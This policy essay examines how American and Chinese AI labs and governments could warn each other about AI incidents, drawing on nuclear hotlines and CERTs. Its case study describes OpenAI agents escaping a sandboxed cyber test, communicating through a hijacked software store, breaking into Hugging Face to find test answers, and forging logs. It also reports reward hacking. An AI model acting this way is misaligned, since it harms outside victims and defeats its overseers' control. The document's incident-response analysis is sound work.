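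The two militaries have an older and steadier arrangement. According to ABC News, the September announcement also promised faster work on military crisis communications, and a working group on that subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. A separate mechanism for maritime safety held a working meeting in Hawaii in May and its annual meeting in Shanghai in November. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (Global Times, 2026) reports that officers there reviewed how both sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and agreed on topics for 2027. An AI channel could adopt a similar annual review, in which officials would go through the year's alerts, including those that should have been sent but weren't, and correct the definitions. The full title of *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says that the two capitals "need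 a habit of talking". Regular meetings don't guarantee contact in a crisis, however, and Beijing has sometimes left calls on military lines unanswered during one.

### "Police themselves"

An American proposal from before the summit gave companies a larger role. Reuters reported in early September that Washington had floated asking American and Chinese labs to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. Of the official ideas that became public in 2026, this is the closest to a lab-to-lab channel. The labs would have shared information at the governments' request.

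Little else is known about it. The claim comes from one anonymous person with knowledge of the planning. That person and Reuters' other source both cautioned that the agenda was still changing. The Jakarta Post's article is a shortened copy of the Reuters report, so it does not independently confirm the claim. The White House declined to comment on the talks, and the Chinese ministries that Reuters asked did not immediately respond. The report does not specify which labs Washington had in mind or whether they would contact each other or officials. "Police themselves" could mean much less than a shared channel, such as each lab watching its own agents more closely and telling its own government when one escaped.

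According to the same source, Washington also wanted to discuss the prospect of a Chinese model able to carry out cyberattacks at the level of Anthropic's Mythos, and the alleged distillation of American models. In June the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot AI of distilling an Anthropic model to help build its K3. Anthropic and Moonshot are both obvious candidates for an exchange about cyberattacks. The plan would have asked Anthropic to share security information with a company that the White House accuses of stealing from it, and Moonshot to cooperate with its accuser.

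Reports of Bessent's remarks on 20 September don't mention the labs as participants, and neither do the two sentences the governments published or the reports of his November speech. Washington may have dropped the idea of including them, Beijing may have refused it, or officials may still be discussing it in private. The public evidence shows no commitment to include them. The governments kept the idea of a warning but made themselves responsible for sending it.

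Company experience did reach the talks indirectly, through Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial Track II dialogue on AI. According to the Reuters source, he had become an important go-between who sounded out Chinese counterparts on American proposals. Reuters had earlier reported that Microsoft's relationship with Beijing was among the deepest of any foreign technology company operating in China. That background would help a go-between get a hearing there, but it would also give suspicious people in Washington a reason to ask whose interests he had in mind.

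### Where outside experts would put the companies

Think tanks that plan for a government forum still have to decide how the labs would take part. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposes an AI Risk and Incident Dialogue in which industry would participate through subgroups. The Center for American Progress has proposed a working group and a "red phone" for emergencies. A subgroup that includes engineers can agree in advance on what a message should contain and which events justify one, but it can't take emergency calls at any hour. A red phone can handle those calls, but whoever answers will probably be an official who needs an engineer to explain the message.

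The choice of lead officials makes this need more pressing. Treasury and trade negotiators have the authority to agree to a channel, but their work doesn't involve training frontier models or reading agents' logs. Reuters' source thought Kratsios and China's science minister, Yin Hejun, might attend the talks, which would have brought the technical side of each government closer. The public statements don't specify who will staff the line.

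Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, told Reuters that a channel where both sides could share observations and jointly monitor incidents would be an important starting point. Joint monitoring would require more from labs than notification does. A government can send an alert based on one report from one company, but to monitor incidents together, both governments would need regular data from many companies, including reports of small failures that companies may have no legal duty to disclose.

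Abiri proposes a different role for the labs. He thinks the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on this would apply to companies without requiring them to speak to each other. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that the Chinese side had expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough, so Beijing might welcome the topic. Bessent has said he expects an exchange of best practices for testing models before release. American officials would have to get much of that material from the labs. Trump signed an order in June for voluntary cybersecurity reviews of frontier models before release, but by early September his administration had not published the criteria.

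### Three ways to connect the labs

Under these ideas, the labs would have one of three roles. They can report to their own government and leave the rest to officials, advise the officials who run the line, or run their own line alongside it and copy their government on each message. In the engineer's case, the choice affects how long the warning takes, who can weaken it and who is responsible for it.

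| Arrangement | Delay | Filtering | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs report only to their own government | Longest: two states handle every message and every question | The lab and both governments can cut or hold the message | Clear for officials, but a technical fault becomes a state's admission |
| Labs advise a government line | Shorter, because engineers help write and read the message | Officials still decide, and advisers may protect their employers | Blurred between the official and the adviser |
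| Labs hold their own line beside it | Shortest for technical facts | The lab's lawyers and managers, plus any state that forbids the call | The lab answers for its facts but cannot speak for its government |

The first difference is delay, illustrated here with invented numbers. The lab needs one hour to write down what it knows. An American agency takes four hours to understand and clear the message, a Chinese agency takes another four to check it, and finding the owner of the servers takes one more, so the warning arrives after ten hours. If engineers sit with the officials at both ends and halve the time each agency needs, it arrives after six. A direct call to a Chinese lab that knows the owner might take two hours. The gap widens with every follow-up question, because each question and answer sent through the agencies has to pass through both governments again.

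None of the three helps a lab notice an incident sooner. Reuters reported in September that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. If an incident goes unnoticed for months, saving eight hours on the telephone will not help much. The direct line is useful in the narrower case where a lab has just found the problem and the harm is still growing.

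Filtering is harder to measure, but a hypothetical example shows why the length of the chain matters. Suppose a warning must pass three desks, at the lab, in Washington and in Beijing, and each desk forwards 90 percent of the warnings it receives. About 73 percent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) get through. Suppose there is also a direct line between the labs that delivers only 70 percent, because cautious company lawyers hold back the rest. If the two routes fail independently, both fail about 8 percent of the time (0.27 × 0.3), so adding the direct line raises the share of warnings that arrive from 73 to 92 percent. But the routes may not fail independently, because a manager who wants to bury an incident can stop both messages, and so can a government that orders its labs to stay silent.

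Government officials and companies have different reasons to withhold information. An official may see a report about a rival's model as a bargaining chip, or may fear that a frank message will embarrass the president before a summit. Companies worry about their reputations; Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Chinese labs are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", when they already struggle to win trust abroad.

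A case from October shows what may happen without a direct line between companies. Investigators with roots in California reported that a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent was seeking information from a map app. Tencent's AI division replied that some agents had shown "unintended web-browsing behavior" during evaluations of other developers' models, and that it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination. Khaleej Times reported both accounts. Tencent may well be right, but it gave its explanation after the accusation was public, when a denial is least convincing. With a direct line, the investigators could have asked Tencent first. A government channel would have been a poor fit because a few agents querying a map app is too minor an incident for two governments to discuss.

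Summaries also lose detail that can be important in incidents involving AI agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July tried to hide their actions by forging logs. A victim who receives one paragraph from a foreign ministry cannot tell whether the sender's own agents have fooled it. An engineer who can ask a counterpart for exact times and addresses, and compare them with records the agents could not reach, has a better chance of finding out. Advisers on a government line could do some of this if officials let them talk to each other.

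Company advisers have a conflict of interest, however. If Chinese officials report strange traffic from American addresses, the people in the United States best able to recognise OpenAI's agents work at OpenAI, and they would be judging whether their own employer had caused the incident. An adviser from Anthropic would be judging a competitor, and might learn about its failures before the public did. Rotating the advisers doesn't solve this, because only a handful of companies have the expertise. A government could employ some technical staff of its own to check what the companies tell it.

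The government channel offers accountability that a company cannot. A lab can tell a Chinese counterpart that the agents are its own and that it has stopped them, but only Washington can promise that no American agency is using the same confusion to break in. Beijing will want that promise before it decides whether to retaliate. A company also should not have the final say on what its country admits. If a lab calls the event an accident and the White House declines to comment hours later, Chinese officials may conclude that one of them is lying. The lab can reduce that risk by sending the US government the same text at the same time, but American officials would then see every warning.

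The channel, as the two governments have announced it, fits the first arrangement. Either government could move to the second without the other's consent, because each chooses who advises its own officials, and Bessent's planned exchange on testing gives Washington a reason to do so. The third would work better for escaped agents that are still running, with the governments using their own line to give assurances that companies cannot. It requires more permission, because both governments would have to tolerate calls between the labs, and each lab would need someone to answer them.

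## Emergency points of contact between companies

A direct line between labs would require a few people on shift, a contact list and a page of rules. An engineer in San Francisco would look up the duty desk at a Chinese lab, prove her identity, send a short message and expect a receipt within minutes. Engineers on both sides would then talk, and each desk would call someone with the authority to shut systems down, even at night.

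Governments already run similar points of contact. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and the other in the Soviet Ministry of Defense, with a secure link for written notices such as warnings of missile launches. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes an American staff that keeps the link open around the clock, translates each message as it arrives and forwards it to the agencies concerned. Gottemoeller and Zhukov say governments need someone to answer and quickly pass the message to those responsible. A line between companies needs this too, along with someone who can stop a model.

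### From the first call to the log

The time limits below are only illustrative, since no American and Chinese labs are known to have agreed on any.

| Step | What happens | Time after the first call |
|---|---|---|
| Register | The caller finds the duty officer and a backup in a shared list | At once |
| Proof | The receiver checks that the caller is genuine | 5 minutes |
| First message | The caller sends a few facts in writing | 10 minutes |
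| Acknowledgement | The receiver confirms that a person has read them | 25 minutes |
| Technical call | Engineers compare times, network addresses and logs | 1 hour |
| Escalation | Each desk reaches someone who can stop a model or cut access | 1 hour, alongside the call |
| Log | Both desks keep a record of every message | Throughout |

The register should list desks as well as people, because people change jobs. Each lab should also keep a paper copy in case an attack locks it out of its files. The labs should have a second way to reach each other, too. On 11 September 2001 the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down, so Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the risk reduction centre to tell Moscow that American forces had gone to a higher alert and that this was "not directed at Russia".

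Software can now imitate voices, so a digital signature is better proof of a caller's identity. Each desk holds a secret key on a small hardware device, and the labs exchange the matching public keys in person when they set up the line. When a call comes in, the receiver sends a random number, the caller's device signs it, and the receiver checks the signature with the public key. The random number has to be new each time, or an impostor could replay an old signature. If the check fails, the receiver hangs up and calls the phone number in the register. The device also has to stay off the lab's ordinary network. The agents that broke into Hugging Face forged logs, and agents that could reach the key could forge a warning or an all-clear.

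*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) describes a suggestion from the risk researcher Christian Ruhl for a text-only line on which the receiving side can confirm receipt without formally replying. A junior officer can then reassure the sender without making any commitment. On a company line, the receipt might give only the time, the officer's name and the words "read and passed on". If no receipt arrives within 15 minutes, the sender tries the backup officer, then the second route, and then tells her own government that the line has failed.

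What escalation can achieve depends on where the system is running. The calling lab can end a training run or cancel its agents' passwords, and should do so before calling. The receiving lab can block accounts on models it hosts and disconnect its own machines. It cannot switch off servers that belong to others, such as a hospital, so its duty officer also needs contacts at hosting companies and at China's national cyber response team. Even with these contacts, nobody can switch off every copy of an open-weight model.

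After an incident, the desks compare digital fingerprints of their logs, short codes that change if anyone alters a word. This stops either lab from secretly rewriting its part and gives them a record to review. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, includes a review after each incident in the government dialogue that IAPS proposes, and two labs could do the same in an afternoon.

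### Rules to settle in advance

San Francisco and Beijing share no office hours. In summer, nine to five in San Francisco is midnight to eight in the morning in Beijing, and nine to five in Beijing is six in the evening to two in the morning in San Francisco. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or a little over four people on 40-hour weeks, before holidays and illness. A large lab can probably find them in its existing security team. A smaller one might have an engineer on call at home, which is slower but much better than a mailbox.

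The nuclear centres show that language coverage can be a problem. A 2020 copy of the State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* page lists six languages in which its officers translate notices, and Chinese is not one of them. Time reported in 2023 that the centre was experimenting with machine translation in case it could not staff every language around the clock. Labs can leave almost nothing to translate in the first message by making it a form with numbered fields and fixed answers in both languages. The technical call is harder because it needs an engineer on each shift who speaks both languages, with machine translation as a backup.

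The duty officer should be able to send the form without asking a lawyer. This is possible if lawyers have cleared the fields in advance, within the limits of each country's law. Anything outside the form waits for their review. The nuclear centre's officers don't have to revisit the rules while on duty. They work from manuals that support staff constantly update in consultation with other agencies, according to the State Department's *NRRC Watch Center* page.

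Each lab should send its own government a copy of the first message as it goes out, without waiting for permission. For an American lab, this would be largely voluntary. Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, though some states have passed reporting laws. The receiving lab would tell its own authorities after acknowledging the message, and an American sender should assume that a Chinese lab will do so immediately. Neither lab should write to the other country's government, because its staff could then be accused of informing for a foreign power.

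Regular test calls help keep an emergency line working. Officers at the American and Russian nuclear centres test their line by contacting each other every two hours. If a line breaks at a random moment, the fault goes unnoticed for half the interval between tests on average, which is about an hour with tests every two hours and three and a half days with weekly tests. For labs, a daily test seems a reasonable compromise, along with an unannounced test every few months that reaches the person who can stop a model.

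Routine messages serve the same purpose and also train staff. The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union in its first year. Time reports that it was still receiving more than 1,000 a year from Russia until Moscow suspended the New START treaty in 2023. After that, it received little except occasional launch notices, though Moscow kept staffing its end. Washington and Beijing have no comparable routine. The Congressional Research Service reports that China apparently gave the United States little notice before it tested a submarine-launched missile in July 2026, although the two countries had previously discussed regular launch notifications.

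### What the state hotlines have shown

The American and Chinese governments already have several direct lines. They set up a presidential telephone link in 1998 and the Defense Telephone Link between their militaries in 2008, extended the military link to video in 2015 and started a cybercrime hotline in 2016. These lines have worked badly in crises. Elmgren and Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. According to Freeman and McFarland's more exact account, Jiang Zemin refused to take President Clinton's call for several days in 1999, and the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador in 2001. The delays therefore lasted hours or days and were deliberate.

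Later attempts at contact also failed. In 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone. Its crew acknowledged radio messages asking for the drone's return, then ignored them. American defence chiefs could not reach their Chinese counterparts during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. The next year China's defence minister refused a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, and his ministry said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere".

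The Defense Telephone Link worked in the autumn of 2020, when Chinese officers feared that President Trump would start a conflict before the election. General Mark Milley used it to tell his counterpart that no attack was coming. Unofficial Track II contacts had alerted the Pentagon to the Chinese fears. According to Elmgren and Koh, a call on this link takes 48 hours' notice. That delay is tolerable when a fear has built up over weeks, but it would make the link useless if AI agents were spreading through a network.

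Beijing took the call that eased its fear of attack in 2020, but refused the one about its own balloon in 2023. If Chinese labs behave similarly, they will answer an American lab much sooner when it admits to losing track of its own agents than when it complains about the Chinese labs' agents. The engineer's call is the first kind, which is fortunately also the more urgent, because her lab knows things about the intrusion that its victims don't.

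One explanation for Beijing's silence is its political system, which Fortune (2023) describes as running on slow consultation among leaders and leaving no room for rival generals to talk in real time. Another is that many Chinese strategists think hotlines encourage the United States to take risks, as seat belts might encourage a driver to speed. The Carnegie Endowment quotes a defence ministry spokesman who said Washington "should not claim that it wants to set up a hotline" while it builds up its forces in the region. AI proposals meet similar suspicion. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see American ideas for limits on a capability "as being a trap". But Beijing also sees some advantages in hotlines, including safety, the chance to signal intentions and a reputation for responsibility, according to the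 Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines*.

A company line would avoid the 48-hour rule, because its duty desk would answer calls without advance notice. It would also put technical staff at both ends, which Elmgren and Koh say the existing government channels lack. It would avoid only part of the wait for leaders. A Chinese lab can acknowledge a call without stating a national position, but an employee who takes OpenAI's call during a crisis may still fear charges of foreign influence, a risk Freeman and McFarland describe for lower-level officials who deal directly with a foreign government. The seat-belt objection would also apply, since a Chinese official could say that the line lets American companies run dangerous experiments and apologise afterwards. The log partly addresses this objection, because a lab that keeps calling about the same failure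 leaves a written record.

Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, argues for a hotline between the American and Chinese governments that would cover military and civilian AI. His models are the US–Soviet hotline of 1963 and a 1971 agreement under which the superpowers warned each other about nuclear accidents and planned missile launches. Before 1963, the Soviet embassy in Washington gave urgent telegrams to a messenger and could only hope he would not delay. In one of Ruhl's scenarios, an American military drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and Washington needs to explain that nobody ordered the drone's actions. In another, China learns that a civilian lab in a third country has built a system that is gathering resources on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure.

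A call about the drone belongs on a government line. For the runaway civilian system, the most useful call would go to the lab that built it. That lab may be in a third country, which is a reason to open the register to labs outside the United States and China. Ruhl concedes that China has ignored such lines in crises, but argues that this makes a shared habit of using them more important. More than 25 years of agreements have not produced that habit between the two governments. Companies may find it easier, because a daily test call between two security desks involves no national prestige.

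### Contacts between cyber response teams

Computer emergency response teams, or CERTs, are a closer precedent than hotlines between heads of state or militaries. They coordinate the response when someone breaks into a network, and both countries and large companies have them. China's national team, CNCERT, also coordinates the other teams in the country. The Diplomat (2015) reported that CNCERT met its Japanese and South Korean counterparts every year, shared data on threats with them and had a 24-hour technical hotline with them. The teams said they also had a procedure for escalating major attacks. Relations between China and Japan were tense, so this is decent evidence that technicians can stay in contact even when their countries distrust each other.

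American and Chinese teams worked together case by case, with no agreed way to handle a request and no list of what one side had to supply before the other would act. The Diplomat suggested that the United States join the yearly "blind drills" of the Asia-Pacific response teams, in which CNCERT took part, and then apply the lessons to its dealings with China.

The two governments did build a cybercrime hotline, but slowly. China had broken off their earlier cyber talks in 2014 after the United States indicted several Chinese officers, according to RAND. Presidents Obama and Xi agreed on the hotline in September 2015, but that December officials still had to define its scope and procedures, according to a text in The World and Japan Database (2015). Officials held a tabletop exercise the following April. The Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level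 Joint Dialogue* (2016) records that the two sides agreed on a work plan in June and decided to test the line before September. The hotline had opened by December 2016, about 15 months after the presidents agreed to it. At the same pace, the AI channel that the two governments promised in September 2026 would open in December 2027.

The Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016) also sets out plans for the two governments to exchange malware samples and malicious network addresses, tell each other whether the material was useful, and hold a roundtable with technology companies early in 2017. It mentions no incident that the hotline helped to resolve. The feedback is worth copying in a hotline between companies, since staff who never learn what happened to their warnings have little reason to send more.

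CNCERT's own figures suggest that it routinely handles foreign requests. China Daily's *CNCERT network security incident disposal cooperation* (2022) reports partnerships with 275 organisations in 82 countries and regions. Another China Daily article (2022) reports that CNCERT and others handled more than ten thousand cross-border incidents in the first half of that year. These are a state body's claims in state media. The incident count includes phishing and malicious scans, and the figures don't show how many requests came from Americans or how quickly anyone answered.

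CNCERT has also been involved in politics. At talks described by the Council on Foreign Relations, Chinese participants complained that Americans undervalued CNCERT's contribution to global cybersecurity. CyberScoop later reported that the centre had accused the United States of cyberattacks, including one that began when attackers broke into a company's mail server. An organisation that takes emergency calls from a country while publishing accusations against it will have trouble winning trust there. Labs should therefore keep the staff who answer emergency calls separate from those who write about their rivals' failings.

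Some company contacts already exist. ransomware.live's *22 CSIRTs / CERTs in China* lists email addresses for response teams, including those of Alibaba, China Mobile and the camera maker Hikvision. An American lab that finds a danger involving Qwen can email Alibaba's security staff. But a listed address doesn't guarantee that anyone will read a message overnight, or that the reader will know who runs the company's AI models. *Frank Communication and Sensible Cooperation to Stem Harmful Hacking*, a proposal from the EastWest Institute, goes further and recommends working groups of companies from both countries. A neutral, technically minded facilitator would form the groups, which would brief both governments.

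### How the line could fail

Digital signatures stop most impersonators, including those using a cloned voice, but they don't help if someone steals the signing device or forces a real officer to use it. They also can't show whether a message is true, only which desk sent it. Labs should therefore limit what they do in response to a single message. After one call, the receiving lab can save logs and watch for the reported addresses. Before the receiving lab cuts off customers or shuts down a model, a second person at the calling lab should confirm the request through another channel, and the receiving lab should find some sign of the problem in its own records.

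When real emergencies are rare, even an accurate officer can escalate mostly false alarms. Suppose a desk receives 200 messages in a year and two of them concern real emergencies. If the officer escalates 95 percent of the real ones and 5 percent of the rest, he wakes his superior about 12 times, and only about one call in six concerns a real emergency. After a few months the superior may stop responding. A stricter trigger would reduce false alarms but might exclude some reports worth receiving. Elmgren and Koh would reserve their government channel for events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response, and agents sitting quietly on a few servers might not qualify. A company line can accept such reports if its first responses take little effort and are easy to undo.

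The officer also needs permission not to act on an alarm. In September 1983 the Soviet early warning system mistakenly showed five American missile launches, and Colonel Stanislav Petrov decided not to escalate the alert. A rule requiring him to pass every alarm upwards would have made the system's error more dangerous.

An officer with too little authority is just as bad. In 1995 Norwegian scientists gave the Russian foreign ministry timely notice of a research rocket launch, but for reasons still unknown the notice never reached the defence ministry. Russian radar operators saw the rocket, and President Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases that control Russia's nuclear weapons. Labs can guard against this kind of failure by giving the duty officer written authority to acknowledge a message, save evidence and suspend a narrow set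 of accounts without further approval. For anything larger, the register should name someone with the power to act, and a deputy, and the unannounced tests should check that one of them answers.

Companies cannot prevent silence ordered by a government. If Beijing tells DeepSeek not to answer, DeepSeek will not answer, and Washington could give an American lab a similar order. The labs can soften the effect a little. A caller can still send the message, since a duty officer who is forbidden to reply can usually still read it. The labs can also name a go-between in case the direct line goes unanswered. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Improving Nuclear Hotlines* (2024) notes that China often uses third parties in this way. Only the two governments can do more, by promising beforehand to leave the labs' line open when they suspend other contacts. Moscow kept its nuclear desk staffed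 after it suspended New START, so such restraint is possible, but China's conduct in 2022 and 2023 gives little reason to count on it.

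## Telling a rival about an incident

The duty officer's form needs fields and a rule for when to send it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good case for working out both, because Hugging Face and the company whose agents attacked it have each published dated accounts. Several Chinese labs also publish their model weights on Hugging Face.

### The July attack

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and had cut the agents off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents turned a software store on the company's research network into a message board and used a flaw in it to get online. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into its servers using passwords and keys that other people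 had left exposed on the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, describes an attack that AI agents ran from start to finish, but the company did not yet know which model was behind them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as an ordinary customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about odd use of internal accounts led OpenAI to start shutting the test down, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

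### What counts as an incident

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, defines an "AI incident" as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm. The harm can be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts both as incidents. This broader definition better suits a channel for urgent warnings, since a warning is most useful before harm occurs, but it also covers many trivial faults that could have caused harm.

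Labs could narrow what they report by listing a few events that always call for a message. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) list three: AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of developer control. They borrow the idea from the World Health Organization, whose member states must report even a single case of smallpox. They think acting before harm is confirmed makes sense when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible damage is likely without action, and no single party can see both the cause and the harm. The July attack closely fits the last condition, because OpenAI had the agents' logs, Hugging Face had the damaged servers, and neither could explain the event until they compared their evidence.

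Gomez and colleagues point out that most existing triggers for reporting an incident apply only after harm has occurred, including nearly all of those in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a plan for reports between the two governments, has the same limitation. A government would report death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or a breach or disruption of critical infrastructure lasting over an hour. OpenAI's agents had probably met none of these conditions when they reached the open internet on 8 July, which was the best moment to stop them.

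As a working definition, labs could call an event an AI incident if a lab's model has seriously harmed someone outside the lab. They could also include cases where the lab has lost control of a model, someone has stolen its weights, or the lab has found someone using it to prepare a mass-casualty weapon or major cyberattack, even if no harm has followed. An incident notification is the message reporting such an event.

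Labs should also count related events together. An OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the board again, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over the software store, so they rebuilt it and restarted testing two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs the company missed or failed to act on. Each may have looked manageable alone, but all involved the same piece of software. EU rules for banks already require firms to add up computer incidents that share a root cause.

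*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) makes a broader proposal, for the two governments, that includes notice of "unexpected frontier model behavior". That would have covered the message board in May, but also many minor incidents, because frontier models very often behave in ways their developers don't expect. Unexpected behaviour that stays inside a lab should be shared through a slower exchange.

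### The urgent notice and the lessons report

An urgent notice covers what the receiver should look for and do now, and some of it will be wrong. On 21 July, for example, OpenAI blamed the attack partly on a "pre-release model". A week later it said that this was an internal prototype it had never planned to release, and that the agents had used exposed credentials on four accounts at four other services.

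The lessons report comes weeks afterwards, explains the causes, and is meant for researchers, not duty officers. Two appeared on 26 August, a 37-page report from OpenAI and a 91-page report from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). If OpenAI had waited for a full analysis before telling Hugging Face, the warning would have come 37 days late. OpenAI asked the outside reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July, which left out the missed warnings of May and June. A lessons report should start from the first sign of trouble, where another lab has most to learn.

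The lesson most useful to a Chinese lab is that agents facing a seemingly impossible task rarely gave up, and some tried riskier and riskier routes. Sharing this lesson requires no attack details. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Any lab can check its own tests for seemingly impossible tasks and give its agents an accepted way to stop.

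Chinese labs have the same underlying problem. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville finds reports across their technical papers of reward hacking, where models score well without doing the task as intended. A June paper by Alibaba's Qwen team calls it an "inevitable consequence" of optimising hard for an imperfect goal.

### The message, field by field

The form below has eight fields. The middle column is a reconstruction of what OpenAI might have sent a Chinese lab on 20 July.

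| Field | Possible entry on 20 July | Nearest OECD field |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | AI agents left a security test and entered another company's servers; nobody ordered it | Description (required) |
| When | Weekend of 11 July, by the victim's account; date of escape not yet known | Date (optional) |
| Systems affected | A model-hosting platform; perhaps other online services | Affected stakeholders (optional) |
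| Containment | Test stopped; copies or footholds elsewhere: unknown | Actions taken (optional) |
| Certainty | Likely, from matching credentials | None |
| Signs to look for | A server name, an account name, fingerprints of stolen credentials | None of its own |
| What to do | Search logs for the signs, replace exposed credentials, keep records | None |
| Next message | In 24 hours, or at once if it spreads | Submitter's contact details (required) |

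The containment field has to allow "unknown" as an answer. OpenAI began stopping the test on 19 July, but its staff did not report that they had shut down all work with that family of models until four days later. On 29 July they found and shut down one more copy. An officer who had ticked "contained" on 20 July would have misled the recipient.

The signs are the most valuable part, because matching credentials, a server name and an account name solved the case. Hugging Face's public notice gave advice and a contact address, but no such signs. If its investigators had found the OpenAI server name by 17 July and had mentioned it when OpenAI wrote to them as a customer, the companies might have made the connection three days sooner.

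A lab can tell a rival about a stolen credential without revealing the credential itself. It runs the credential through a one-way function, which produces a short code, and sends only the code. The rival runs its own credentials through the same function and looks for a match. Nobody can log in with the code. The method is safe for long random keys, but an attacker could guess a short password by trying likely ones until one produces the same code.

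The sender leaves out the model's architecture, size, training method and test scores, along with working attack details, the victim's data and the names of staff. The receiver needs none of these to protect itself. The sender reports a software flaw to the software's maker, as OpenAI did on 6 July when it reported one to JFrog, which makes the software store. The form still reveals something about what the sender's models can do. Anyone reading OpenAI's message would have learned that the company had agents capable of breaking into a well-defended platform, even if the message left out the model's name.

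The OECD framework has a different purpose, which is to help policymakers see patterns across many incidents. Its designers started with 88 possible criteria and kept 29. The seven mandatory ones are a title, a description, the AI system's part in the event, the submitter, supporting material, the severity, and the type of harm. The date is optional, though an engineer searching logs needs it first. Another optional field is for steps to reproduce the incident, which are sensible to include for a faulty chatbot but dangerous to include for a cyberattack. The form works better as the cover sheet of a lessons report. Its severity scale, from "hazard" to "disaster", is worth copying because officers can tick a box in either language.

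The bilateral proposal comes closer to what a duty desk needs, since its summary covers the nature of the failure, containment, impact and follow-up. But it also requires a model card, which describes a model's abilities and limits. For an unreleased research model, that would give a rival much of what the lab most wants to hide. The reporting deadline could also pass before the lab discovers the incident. Governments would report within 48 hours of the incident, which in July would have meant by the 15th, four days before the alert that led OpenAI to the attack. The 48 hours should start when the lab discovers the problem.

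### What a Chinese lab could have used

| Date in 2026 | State of knowledge | Useful message to a Chinese lab |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June to 6 July | OpenAI knows its agents misused a software store | Check whether your agents leave each other notes in shared tools |
| 11 to 13 July | The attack is under way; OpenAI has not noticed | None from OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face knows that AI agents broke in, but not whose | Replace your access keys; do you recognise these signs? |
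| 19 July | OpenAI sees its agents misbehaving inside its network | A holding notice: outside effects unknown |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face match their evidence | The full form |
| 21 July | OpenAI takes responsibility in public | Signs that are not in the public statement |
| 28 July | OpenAI has found four affected accounts elsewhere | An update, with the services' consent |
| 26 August | Both reports are out | Invitation to a technical discussion |

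Staff at Alibaba or DeepSeek who read Hugging Face's public post on 16 July already had the most urgent advice, to replace their access keys and review recent activity, four days before anyone knew who was responsible. A private channel would also have given them signs to look for, and provided a way to ask each lab whether the agents were its own. The answer is less useful for open-weight models, because a lab can check its own agents but not those of a stranger who downloaded its model.

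A Chinese model was used in the response. Hugging Face first tried hosted commercial models, but they refused to analyse the attackers' commands because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to analyse more than 17,000 logged events in hours. Xiao writes that the model helped contain the incident, but Hugging Face credits it only with the analysis. Because Z.ai's staff didn't need to do anything, the episode supports the case for open weights more than the case for a safety channel.

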